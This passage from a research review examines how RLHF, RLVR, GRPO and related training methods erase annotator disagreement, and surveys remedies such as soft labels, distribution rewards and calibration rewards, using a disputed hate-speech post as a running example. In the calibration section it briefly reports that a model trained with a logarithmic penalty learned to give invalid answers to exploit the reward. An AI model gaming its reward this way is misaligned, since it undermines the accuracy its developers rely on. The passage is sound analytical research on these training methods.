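Recognition training leaves the one-sided default in place. To change the default as well, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer decides in advance how often each view should appear. Training then maximises

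average reward − β × KL(model, reference model) − λ × KL(views expressed, target)

The first two terms are ordinary RLHF. The third compares the share of answers that express each view with the developer's target, and λ sets how much that counts. The researchers prove that the best policy under this objective changes only how often each view appears. Among the answers that express a given view, the proportions stay as RLHF would have set them. The share of each view *s* is proportional to

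RLHF share(*s*)^(β/(β+λ)) × target(*s*)^(λ/(β+λ))

For our post, suppose the reward model has learned the 60/40 split, the reference model is evenly split and β is 0.1. A model trained with ordinary RLHF would call the post hateful 98% of the time. With a 60/40 target and λ at 1, it would do so 68% of the time. Weakening the tie to the reference model can't raise that figure above 69%, so training harder for reward can't by itself eliminate the minority's answer.

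A judge model first decides whether a prompt bears on the chosen dimension. If it does, the judge rates the position of each sampled answer from 1 to 7, and answers earn a bonus when their position has recently been rarer than the target requires. In one of two runs, the researchers rewarded answers that favoured achievement and competition, while setting a target for views on hierarchy with as many answers at one end of the scale as at the other. The share of questions on which the model's default was on the rewarded side rose from 43% at the first saved checkpoint to 97%. Over the whole run, the KL divergence between the model's views on hierarchy and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, which rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

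The method moved answers towards a chosen spread, but neither run tested the case that matters most here, in which the reward pushes directly against the target. The reward and the target concerned different dimensions in both runs, whereas on our post a reward for the majority's answer would conflict with the target. The target also applied to all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet it by calling the same 60% of disputed posts hateful every time and never calling the other 40% hateful. That would hide the disagreement over each post. Dierking and colleagues leave the question of whether the method preserves steerability to future work.

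### Training data that favour no side so clearly

Few developers would train a model to take the same side on every question. In a hate speech dataset, the majority label is "hateful" for some posts and "not hateful" for others, so a model can't succeed by always favouring one label. The CDEval runs are closer to a dataset in which one group of annotators always determines the majority label, for example because its members have a stricter idea of hate speech and outnumber everyone else.

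In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues found that more ordinary data had milder and more varied effects. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on public datasets, asked them 550 questions about contested topics at intervals during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, left the same model's share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised its share of supporting answers by 15 points.

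Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training does little to change the positions a model already takes, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take similar positions. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed clearly different values, preference training did shift the models. Even with standard data, some of the effects seem larger than their conclusion suggests. On abortion, immigration and climate change, all three preference methods they tried reduced the share of neutral answers by 5 to 24 percentage points.

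Keeping the minority's votes in the training data doesn't guarantee a better result. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compares ways of training models to detect sexism in Arabic comments. Using soft labels or separate labels from each annotator did more to change which comments the models and annotators agreed on than to improve their overall agreement. The models trained on soft labels were barely better than a simple system based on word counts at ranking comments by how much they divided people.

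### Verifiable rewards on survey questions

None of these experiments used RLVR. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it directly to contested questions in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*. They gave Qwen3-4B up to twelve facts about a real respondent to a Pew survey, such as age, religion and political party. The model reasoned about a question, chose an answer, and earned a reward if the respondent had given the same answer. They compared this with SFT on the full distribution of answers, and with a version of RLVR that added a bonus for matching the answers of demographic groups.

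| Results on questions used in training | Matches the individual's answer | Jensen-Shannon divergence from group answers (lower is better) | Correlation with real differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| SFT on the distribution | 47% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| RLVR | 52% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| RLVR with distribution bonus | 52% | 0.068 | 0.33 |

Rewarding exact matches did not make the model worse at representing disagreement. After training, its answers were closer to those of real groups, and on 65 new questions the divergence also fell, from 0.120 to 0.103. Some of this improvement may be due to a round of SFT before the RLVR, because the table's baseline is the model without either.

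The personal details probably explain why the outcome is better than the theory for a single post would suggest. In the earlier example of two equal communities, 80% of annotators in the first and 40% in the second call the post hateful. A model that knows each person's community earns the most reward by always answering "hateful" for the first and "not hateful" for the second. Overall, its answers split 50/50, which is close to the real 60/40 split, but they never reflect the minority view within either community.

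SFT on the distribution, by contrast, reproduced the overall shares almost perfectly but captured the differences between groups less well than the untrained model did.

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train models on moral dilemmas. A small judge model set the rewards by checking answers against criteria written by people. DAPO, a method that maximises reward, scored higher on every test than FlowRL, a method designed to keep a variety of good answers. On dilemmas about everyday life, for example, DAPO raised a Qwen model's score from 0.37 to 0.67, while FlowRL raised it to 0.60. The researchers had expected FlowRL to do better than reward-maximising methods. When they mapped high-scoring answers by meaning, answers to moral dilemmas clustered more tightly than answers to mathematics problems.

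Zhang and colleagues conclude that training for moral reasoning doesn't necessarily need methods that protect diversity. That follows if the aim is to satisfy the judge's criteria, but the scores don't show whether the answers cover the range of views that people hold. In one example, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six answers from three differently trained models all weighed both options, then recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand. The answers do well on Overton pluralism because each considers both options, but they all reach the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that diversity can also mean representing minorities, which they did not measure.

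*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports that accuracy and diversity improved together when training rewarded both. The correct answer depended on the role the model was reasoning from, so a single prompt could have several correct answers. The diversity reward applied to the text of the reasoning, not to the verdict.

The training algorithm can also cancel a reward meant to protect minority answers. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. The researchers used a reward designed to reproduce a human distribution of answers, in which each answer earns twice the share of people who give it, minus a penalty for matching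 the other samples.

With two samples per prompt, if both label our post "hateful", each earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and because the rewards are equal, the algorithm changes nothing. The same happens if both are "not hateful". If they differ, "hateful" earns 1.2 and "not hateful" earns 0.8, so the algorithm reinforces "hateful". The penalty for repetition has no effect because it always falls on both samples equally. The model therefore learns to answer "hateful" every time, even though a 60/40 split would earn the highest average reward.

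Gao and colleagues confirmed the prediction with a 9-billion-parameter model on international survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO raised the squared error between the model's answers and people's from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each answer for its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08. Using more samples per question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. By the researchers' formula, standard GRPO with eight samples would still settle at 73% "hateful" on our post.

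## Training methods that reward the whole distribution of judgements

If training for one expected answer makes models worse at representing disagreement, different training should make them better. Trying such training also tests whether the loss is inevitable. It is not inevitable if a model can learn to represent the 40 annotators who did not call our post hateful and still identify the majority's answer as reliably as before. Whether the training is worthwhile also depends on its drawbacks and on whose judgements the model learns to match.

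### Learning from many answers by the same person

A prompt can show a model someone's views through examples instead of stating them. Given ten posts that one annotator has labelled, the model should be able to predict that annotator's next label. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this ability in-context steerability. They tested it with Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, ratings of chatbot answers and draws from random distributions.

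They first compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches.

The models had not lost the general ability to use examples. On eight tests of general ability that also included examples in the prompt, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models priors too strong for a few examples to override, but they did not test this explanation.

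Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, applies SFT to a base model, but each training text contains many answers from one source instead of a single ideal reply. In our example, a text would describe the task and then list posts in random order, each followed by the same annotator's label. Training penalises only the model's predictions of the labels. When the model predicts the first label, it has no information about the annotator, so it does best to match the split among annotators in general. If the first ten labels are strict, it does better to raise its probability of "hateful" for the eleventh. The same penalty therefore trains the model both to produce a realistic spread of answers and to adapt to a particular person.

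In a fifth of the texts, the researchers leave out the description, so the model has to infer the task from the answers. They also train the model on the data only once, because a model that starts to memorise individual answers no longer gives accurate probabilities.

On seven datasets that the models had not trained on, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distributions was 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. But Spectrum Tuning did better than the base models in only 10 of 21 comparisons, made no significant difference in 10 and did worse in one. On international survey questions, for example, Gemma's divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077, while Qwen's was 0.088 before and 0.090 after.

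The results for steerability were similar. Accuracy at predicting a held-out person's choices matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, improved in 3 and fell in 2. On tasks with free-text answers, 28 of 33 comparisons showed no significant difference. The base models were already good at this, as we would expect from their training. Tuning more clearly helped the models follow descriptions. When a description specified which answers were allowed, the tuned models put over 90% of their probability on those answers, while the base models put only about half.

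These tests used the probabilities that models assigned to answers, so they measured emulation. The instruction-tuned models might have done much better if they had stated percentages, as post-trained models did in SimBench.

Starting the training from the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models gave the same average divergence, 0.069, and slightly worse steerability, so the damage from ordinary post-training was largely reversible. The kind and amount of data also mattered. Training on 3,900 texts from Spectrum Suite gave a divergence of 0.086, compared with 0.111 for the same number of texts in the same format whose questions had single correct answers. But 0.086 was no better than the base models' divergence, so improving on them required something closer to the full 38,800 texts.

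The main drawback is weaker general ability. On standard tests, the Spectrum-tuned models did about as well as the base models but generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones. The method shows that developers can restore a realistic spread of answers, but not that one model can both do this and be a first-rate assistant. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the two aims may conflict enough to require separate models. The method also depends on having individual answers from many populations, because its target is the distribution of answers in whichever population the prompt describes.

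### Training on vote shares

Soft-label training is simpler, because it changes only the labels. With our post's soft label, the loss for a model that gives "hateful" a probability of *q* is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

With the majority label, it is just −log *q*.

| Model's probability of "hateful" | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
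| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

A model that assigns 90% probability to the majority answer can reduce its loss on the majority label by raising that probability, and its loss on the soft label by lowering it. The soft-label loss never falls below 0.67, the entropy of the annotators' split.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of training on three datasets, which were ChaosNLI, a set of politeness ratings and a set of ambiguous photographs. They trained a small classifier on top of a fixed model that converts each text or image into numbers. Soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two. They improved the fit to the annotators' votes on all three. Singh and colleagues put the average reduction in Kullback-Leibler divergence at 32%, but their detailed results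 show a reduction that large only for the photographs. The reduction was 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, which makes the average about 20%.

Their classifiers' uncertainty also matched annotator disagreement more closely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the annotators' votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

Soft labels might help only because they make a model less confident about everything. Label smoothing does this without extra annotators, by mixing the majority label with an equal share for every option. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared soft labels with five strengths of label smoothing on ChaosNLI, using a stronger classifier that learned from the text itself.

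The correlation between the entropies was 0.49 with majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 with soft labels. Smoothing brought the predictions closer to the votes on average, but it could not teach the model which items divide people. The heaviest smoothing beat soft labels on the most divisive third of items, with a divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but its divergence on the clearest third was more than twice as high (0.265 against 0.121). Guessing 50% has the same weakness, since it scores well only on contested items. Accuracy was 76.9% with majority labels and 77.8% with soft labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

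### How many annotators a soft label needs

Soft labels require more annotation than majority labels. Few projects could afford the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI, so Kohli also trained models on random subsets of the votes. The table shows what share of the full improvement over majority labels was achieved with each number of annotators.

| Annotators per item | Closeness to the vote shares | Identifying divisive items |
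|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Even three annotators are useful if the project keeps their separate votes. Identifying divisive items takes more annotators, because three votes often agree by chance on an item that would split a larger group. Kohli found the same pattern in a dataset of judgements about whether chatbot conversations were safe. These figures slightly understate how many annotators are needed, since Kohli used all 100 votes when choosing which version of each model to keep. They also don't show whether a project with a fixed budget should collect more votes per item or label more items.

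With few annotators, training on individual votes may work better than training on vote shares (soft labels). In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on one randomly chosen annotator's label per image, with a new draw on each pass through the data. They prove that the expected loss is the same as with soft labels. With five votes per image, this method gave a loss of 0.560 against the full set of votes, compared with 0.586 for soft labels. With all the votes, the two methods performed about equally well (0.505 and 0.510) and far better than majority labels (0.728). The method also lets developers train on disagreement when their software accepts only one label per item.

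Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers that choose between fixed options. The improvement is also not guaranteed, since the results on sexism in Arabic comments were weak.

### Effects beyond the training questions

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) applied the same idea to a chatbot, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. After the model was trained on the distribution of answers to Pew survey questions, its average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers was 0.13 on new questions, compared with about 0.22 across the whole dataset before training. Softening the original model's probabilities by one common factor reduced the distance only to 0.17.

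The improvement spread to other subjects. Jo trained separate models on questions about eight topics, such as religion, politics and technology, and tested each on the other topics. The match improved in all but one case, and some of the largest gains were between related topics. For example, training on politics considerably improved the match on questions about trust in institutions. Developers may therefore not need survey data on every disputed question.

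The training also made the model less accurate on almost all of the 15 subjects Jo examined from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Jo suggests that training on answer letters may have made the model worse at using answer letters in general.

Jo trained a second model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what people read besides books. The model's MMLU scores rose, but its stories stopped too early about a third of the time, and its jokes ended before the punchline. It had probably learned to stop early because the training answers were only a few words long. Jo did not train comparison models on the most common answers alone, so we cannot tell whether any of these effects came from learning a distribution or would have followed from any training on such short answers.

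### Predicting disagreement one annotator at a time

The Learning with Disagreements competition, LeWiDi, compared approaches on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on 15 teams that predicted judgements of sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference. Teams predicted the vote shares for each item in one task and each annotator's label in the other.

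Opt-ICL came first overall in both. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on a large collection of datasets with human disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, the system put as many of that annotator's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. It then added up the individual predictions to get the vote shares. The second- and third-placed systems also built the vote shares from individual predictions, which suggests that predicting each annotator's label helps to predict how the annotators will split.

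The annotator's own earlier labels helped Opt-ICL most. Demographic details made almost no difference once it had those labels. The broad training on disagreement, which drew on the same kind of data as Spectrum Tuning, improved results only for irony. With smaller models, however, one team found that the annotator's nationality and ethnicity helped.

Larger models did not always do better either. Twinhter, a system built on the much smaller BERT model, came first at predicting individual labels on the two smallest datasets, each of which had four annotators. The leading systems on these datasets also used the annotators' written explanations. An explanation can reveal the label it justifies, so these results may be weaker evidence of how well a system can anticipate disagreement.

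Ruiz and colleagues, who had found that averaging predictions works better than best-of-N sampling, came fifth on vote shares. Averaging might have the advantage because the errors in different samples partly cancel. For example, if three samples predict that 50%, 60% and 75% of annotators will call our post hateful, the average is about 62%. Best-of-N has to choose one of the three, which requires a scorer that can recognise the best prediction. In mathematics, the scorer can check whether each step of a solution is valid. But a sensible explanation of why readers might disagree is compatible with a split of 50/50 or 75/25, so checking the reasoning doesn't identify the right number.

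Every annotator in the competition's test set had also labelled training items, so the competition did not test predictions for new people. To represent the public this way, a company would need a labelling history from each person in a representative sample. Even then, the model would be trained to predict the judgements of the people in that sample, not those of the wider public.

### Rewarding a match to the votes

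Reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward favours the majority's answer even when the training data contain every vote. One solution is to have the model predict how the votes were split. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to output a probability for each label. Its reward is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between those probabilities and the annotators' vote shares. They multiply this reward by the normalised entropy of the votes to give divisive items more weight.

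For our post, an answer of "60% hateful, 40% not hateful" scores 0.97, while "100% hateful" scores about 0.50. Reinforcement learning may still push the model towards always giving the same answer, but that answer includes the minority's share. The method therefore trains the model to estimate how judgements are divided rather than to imitate the people who make them.

Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards and tested it on ChaosNLI. One reward was for giving the majority label a high probability.

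| Reward | Distance from the vote shares | Agreement with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.375 | 60% |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 70% |
| Vote shares, all items weighted equally | 0.192 | 74% |
| Vote shares, more weight on divisive items | 0.181 | 77% |

This is some of the most direct evidence on the central question. Rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate but worse at representing disagreement. With the same model and training algorithm, a reward for matching the vote shares improved both accuracy and the representation of disagreement, so the trade-off came from the reward, at least on this task.

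On recordings of emotional speech, however, the majority-label reward brought the model closer to the listeners' votes, reducing the distance from 0.640 to 0.580. The vote-share reward reduced it only slightly further, to 0.544. The untrained model was so far from listeners' judgements that learning the most common answer was an improvement.

The extra weight on divisive items may not explain the difference between the table's last two rows. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the training algorithm, GRPO, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. The weight multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by the same number, so the division cancels almost all of its effect, except that unanimous items, whose entropy is zero, contribute nothing. Some of the gain may be ordinary variation between training runs.

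The price is several votes per item (100 for ChaosNLI and 5 to 12 for the emotion datasets), and the target is those annotators.

It is harder to reward single answers so that their spread matches the votes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners*. About ten people judged the emotion, warmth and confidence of each of 3,000 spoken replies, and the researchers used half of the replies for training. The model produced 16 answers for each recording. One version of the reward compared the share of listeners who gave a label with the label's share of the other 15 answers, so the reward was higher for labels that the model gave less often than the listeners did.

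Training with the distribution-based reward produced 69.6% agreement with the majority label, compared with 77.8% for a reward equal to the share of listeners who gave the same label as the model. This second reward is the average score for exactly matching a random listener, so in theory it should favour the majority. The distribution-based reward did better on macro-F1, which counts rare labels as much as common ones (50.1% against 47.6%).

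Here, rewarding the whole distribution did reduce accuracy. Some loss is expected, because a model that faithfully calls our post hateful 60% of the time will disagree with the majority label in the other 40% of its answers. But both of Jiang and colleagues' scores use the majority label as the reference, so they don't show how closely the answers matched the full set of votes. Gao and colleagues' analysis is also a reason for caution, because standard GRPO can pull a model trained with rewards of this kind back towards the majority.

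### Several reward models instead of one

Preference matching and stance-distribution matching keep one reward model and change the rest of the objective. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For our post, two reward models would be enough, one with a weight of 0.6 that favours "hateful" and one with a weight of 0.4 that favours "not hateful".

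A developer then trains a separate language model with each reward model. The system can pick one of these language models at random according to the weights, let users choose one, or combine the models' answers into one that presents several views. Each language model can express a single view, since the variety comes from having several models.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable, so they build an approximate one step by step. The first reward model learns the vote shares, and each later one learns the remaining errors.

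The tests used four preference datasets, although models supplied the ratings in one. Sets of two to four reward models had lower errors than any single reward model could achieve, and the improvement tapered off after about six models.

That comparison is weaker than it seems, because it counts only which answer a single reward model scores higher. Judged this way, a single model has a squared error of at least 0.4², or 0.16, on our post. But a Bradley-Terry reward model can also express a 60/40 split through the gap between its scores. The stronger argument for using several reward models is that training a language model on that gap still tends to amplify the majority's answer.

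Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 answers to the same prompt instead of training those language models. The rankings differed considerably within each set. Training and running several language models would multiply the computation required. The method works without information about who the annotators are, but this means it can't show whose view each reward model represents, since many different populations could produce the same vote shares.

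Another option is a single reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. The one in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) was more likely to predict several peaks when raters disagreed more. Such a model preserves information about disagreement, but a developer who trains a chatbot on its average score would discard that information.

### Likeness to people and reasoning from roles

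Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use examples of human work to counter the narrowing effect of verifiable rewards. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell human answers from the language model's. The reward is

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it)

If the model overuses a phrase or a kind of plot, the discriminator learns to recognise it and the reward falls. Training therefore favours answers that are as varied as people's.

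In a test on fixing faulty programs, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human programmers'. Ordinary RLVR reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program. In a test on writing stories, a judge model's verdict replaced the correctness check. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, and its stories were more varied than those from RLVR.

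These results show that accuracy and variety can coexist when there are many good answers, but they don't solve the problem of our example post. If the majority label decides what is correct, an answer of "not hateful" earns zero reward however human it sounds, so VARL would preserve variety only among the reasons for "hateful". The method also requires a second model during training and many human-written examples (22,000 program fixes and 25,000 stories). It trains the model to write like the people who produced those examples, and the stories came from the more popular entries on a Reddit forum.

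Role-based training allows more than one answer to count as correct. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, a model first invents roles likely to disagree about a question, such as stakeholders in a decision. It reasons several times from each role and keeps that role's most common answer. The researchers join the reasoning from three roles into one text and fine-tune the model on 2,700 such texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards both correct answers and varied wording.

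A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on international opinion questions rose from 33% to 49%. The same training without the reward for variety reached 47%, so most of the gain did not depend on that reward. On questions about ethics, adding the reward lowered the model's accuracy from 69.5% to 66.8%.

The method needs little data, but the model itself supplies the perspectives during fine-tuning. The method also takes a majority vote within each role by keeping only the most common answer. If the model invents a role for a member of the group our post targets, it will learn one opinion for that role, even though members of the group disagree. The researchers measured accuracy and variety but did not compare the spread of answers with that of a human population.

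### Rewarding honest confidence

RLVR usually gives a model no reason to admit doubt and, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, encourages guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in which the model states a confidence *q* along with its answer. The reward is

1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is correct, and −*q*² if it is wrong

The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being correct. If that chance is *p*, stating it earns *p*² on average. Answers more likely to be correct therefore earn more on average, and the reward doesn't favour a worse answer just because its chance of being correct is easier to judge.

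A logarithmic penalty would also reward honest confidence, but it can make a nonsense answer score higher than an honest one. If we check the answer to our post against a random annotator, "hateful" with 60% confidence would score an average of 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07, while a nonsense answer with zero confidence would score 0. In a simple test, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give invalid answers and its accuracy fell to zero, compared with 34% for the squared penalty.

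RLCR needs no annotation beyond the reference answers that RLVR already uses, but what the model learns about disagreement depends on those answers. If they are majority labels, the model earns the most reward on our post by answering "hateful" with 100% confidence, which hides the 40 dissenting votes.

If the reference is instead a randomly chosen annotator's label, the best policy is to answer "hateful" with 60% confidence, which earns 0.36, compared with 0.16 for answering "not hateful" with 40% confidence. The stated confidence equals the majority's share, so the model has learned to estimate the split. But it still calls the post hateful every time, so its emulation has not improved. With three possible labels, a confidence of 60% would not show how the remaining 40% was divided between the other two.

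Improving disagreement calibration can also make confidence calibration look worse, as Baan and colleagues showed with their ideal classifier. In Kohli's experiments, training on soft labels reduced the model's divergence from the annotators' votes (0.226 to 0.136) but raised its standard calibration error (0.036 to 0.098). A developer who chose between those two models by standard calibration error would keep the one that represents disagreement less well.

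## Effects where models label, judge and advise

Training that preserves disagreement needs extra annotation and sometimes weakens general ability, so its value depends on what losing that disagreement does to people who use the models or are affected by them. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models with stored human votes. These comparisons reveal errors that could harm people, but seldom show whether anyone was harmed.

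### Labelling posts and flagging the disputed ones

A moderation system has to either leave our post up or take it down, so it doesn't need to emulate the annotators. But to send disputed posts to a human moderator, it needs at least a rough estimate of how much people would disagree.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four collections of online posts and comments that people had rated for hate, violence, offensiveness or acceptability. It counted "ghost predictions", in which a model chose a rating that none of the item's annotators had given.

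The paper concludes that larger models were more confident and further from the annotators, but its detailed results are more mixed. The larger models were less confident overall, and more confident only in their ghost predictions, which are ratings that no annotator shared. They also generally made fewer ghost predictions than the smaller models, with one dataset as the main exception. The concern is that when a larger model did make a ghost prediction, low confidence was less likely to alert users to it.

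The number of ghost predictions also depends on the number of annotators. If 10% of people would choose a rating, a panel of six would miss it 53% of the time, and a panel of 32 only 3% of the time. Three of the datasets had about six annotators per item, and the one with 32 had the fewest ghost predictions. More importantly, a model that gave every post the majority label would never make a ghost prediction, however many minority judgements it left out.

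Lai and colleagues also identified the quarter of annotators whose profiles were closest to each model's. If demographic group made no difference, this quarter would include about 25% of each group. When the model profiles came from three of the datasets, it included about 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. This pattern hardly varied between models, so the researchers suspect that it comes from the pretraining data. But when the model profiles came from the dataset that these annotators had rated, the pattern differed between models, and the young African men were the second-closest of ten groups to the largest Llama model. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training contributed.

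*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested more directly whether a model's confidence can be used to identify disputed items, using 142,658 comments and a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The model's AUROC, the chance that a disputed comment gets a higher uncertainty score than an undisputed one, was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the model gave a comment a 97% probability of being toxic, only 49% of people on average had called it toxic.

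Other systems did better than the commercial model, which scored 0.56 on 435 comments. A general language model with 120 billion parameters scored 0.58, and specialist toxicity classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Even a simple word-based classifier trained only on majority labels scored 0.70 on the full set. Training on majority labels therefore doesn't always prevent a model from recognising disputed items. As with the thousand similar posts discussed earlier, a classifier can learn that comments of a certain kind receive different labels.

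Asking more questions can also help. Yadav asked the commercial model whether each comment was an insult, a threat, obscene and so on, and measured how uncertain the model was about six such questions. This raised its score from 0.46 to 0.75. The improvement disappeared on comments from a hate speech dataset, where the score was 0.52.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) used steerability to find disputed posts. The study gave one model five different instructions, such as to prioritise protection from harm or to prioritise freedom of expression, and asked for a decision and reasons from each perspective. On 1,000 hate speech items, a single model's stated confidence identified disputed posts with an AUROC of 0.61. A score based on the five decisions and the similarity of their reasons reached 0.72. Five copies with identical instructions gave no such advantage, so the improvement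 came from the different perspectives.

It isn't clear how useful this would be in practice. On 762 of the 1,000 items, fewer than four of the five perspectives agreed, and no platform could send three quarters of its posts to human reviewers. Wawer and Chudziak therefore propose prioritising cases where the reasons are similar but the decisions differ. They did not test the system with professional moderators.

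### When a disputed post does not need review

A platform may have more important needs than finding disputed posts. Yadav considers a platform that penalises leaving up a toxic post five times as much as removing a harmless one, and penalises human review half as much as a wrongful removal. If we treat the share of people who call a post toxic as the probability that it is toxic, the expected penalties are as follows.

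| Share who call the post toxic | Leave it up | Remove it | Send it to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 17% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

On these assumptions, review is the best option for posts that between 10% and 50% of people call toxic. Our post is above that range, so the platform should remove it without review, even though 40 of 100 people would object to its removal. If both mistakes have a weight of 1 and review has a weight of 0.3, the platform should instead send our post to a person. Yadav acknowledges that the right choice depends on how the platform weighs the two mistakes, but the calculation also requires a good estimate of the split.

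Many posts are also easy to judge. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that only 2.7% of a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky were unsafe. Two annotators agreed closely across the whole collection (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81). Both were co-authors, so they may have agreed more than the public would. A third co-author settled the remaining disagreements, which again left one label per post.

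In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), several language models labelling Bengali social media posts often defaulted to common labels, such as "no" for hatefulness. The models agreed with one another on these labels, but their agreement on rare categories was close to random. High overall agreement between models can therefore hide poor performance on the categories that matter most to a small group.

These studies show errors in labels and in the choice of posts for review. They don't measure how many people had a legitimate post removed or saw a harmful one as a result.

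### Judges whose preferences become training data

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to compare answers. These models should give two answers similar scores when people are divided between them, so they also need to estimate how much people disagree.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had compared or rated the same answers. People often disagreed about matters of taste, such as the length of an answer, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements examined in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Refusals on safety grounds played a part in 16% of those in the first and none in the second, so most of the minority judgements were not moral or political.

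The researchers then trained a reward model to predict people's scores on a scale from 1 to 5, using the annotators' majority vote as the label. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when people agreed on the better one. The gap was 1.34 when some people strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most people called the answers equal. In theory, a reward model with enough votes can learn a 60/40 split, but these models scored strongly disputed pairs much like agreed ones, even when trained on all the individual labels.

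Zhang and colleagues found the same fault in language models that judge chatbots. The judges consistently picked a winner where people disagreed, and they penalised chatbots for refusing unsafe requests or for asking what an unclear request meant. The judges might also penalise a chatbot for asking which standard of hate speech the user had in mind, although the study didn't test this.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. They compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The correlations were substantially weaker for the answers that divided people most. Some of this difference may be a statistical effect, because an answer that divides people usually has an average rating near the middle, and correlations tend to shrink when the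 ratings cover a narrower range. The comparison also used only average ratings, so it doesn't show whether the models could have predicted how people's ratings were split.

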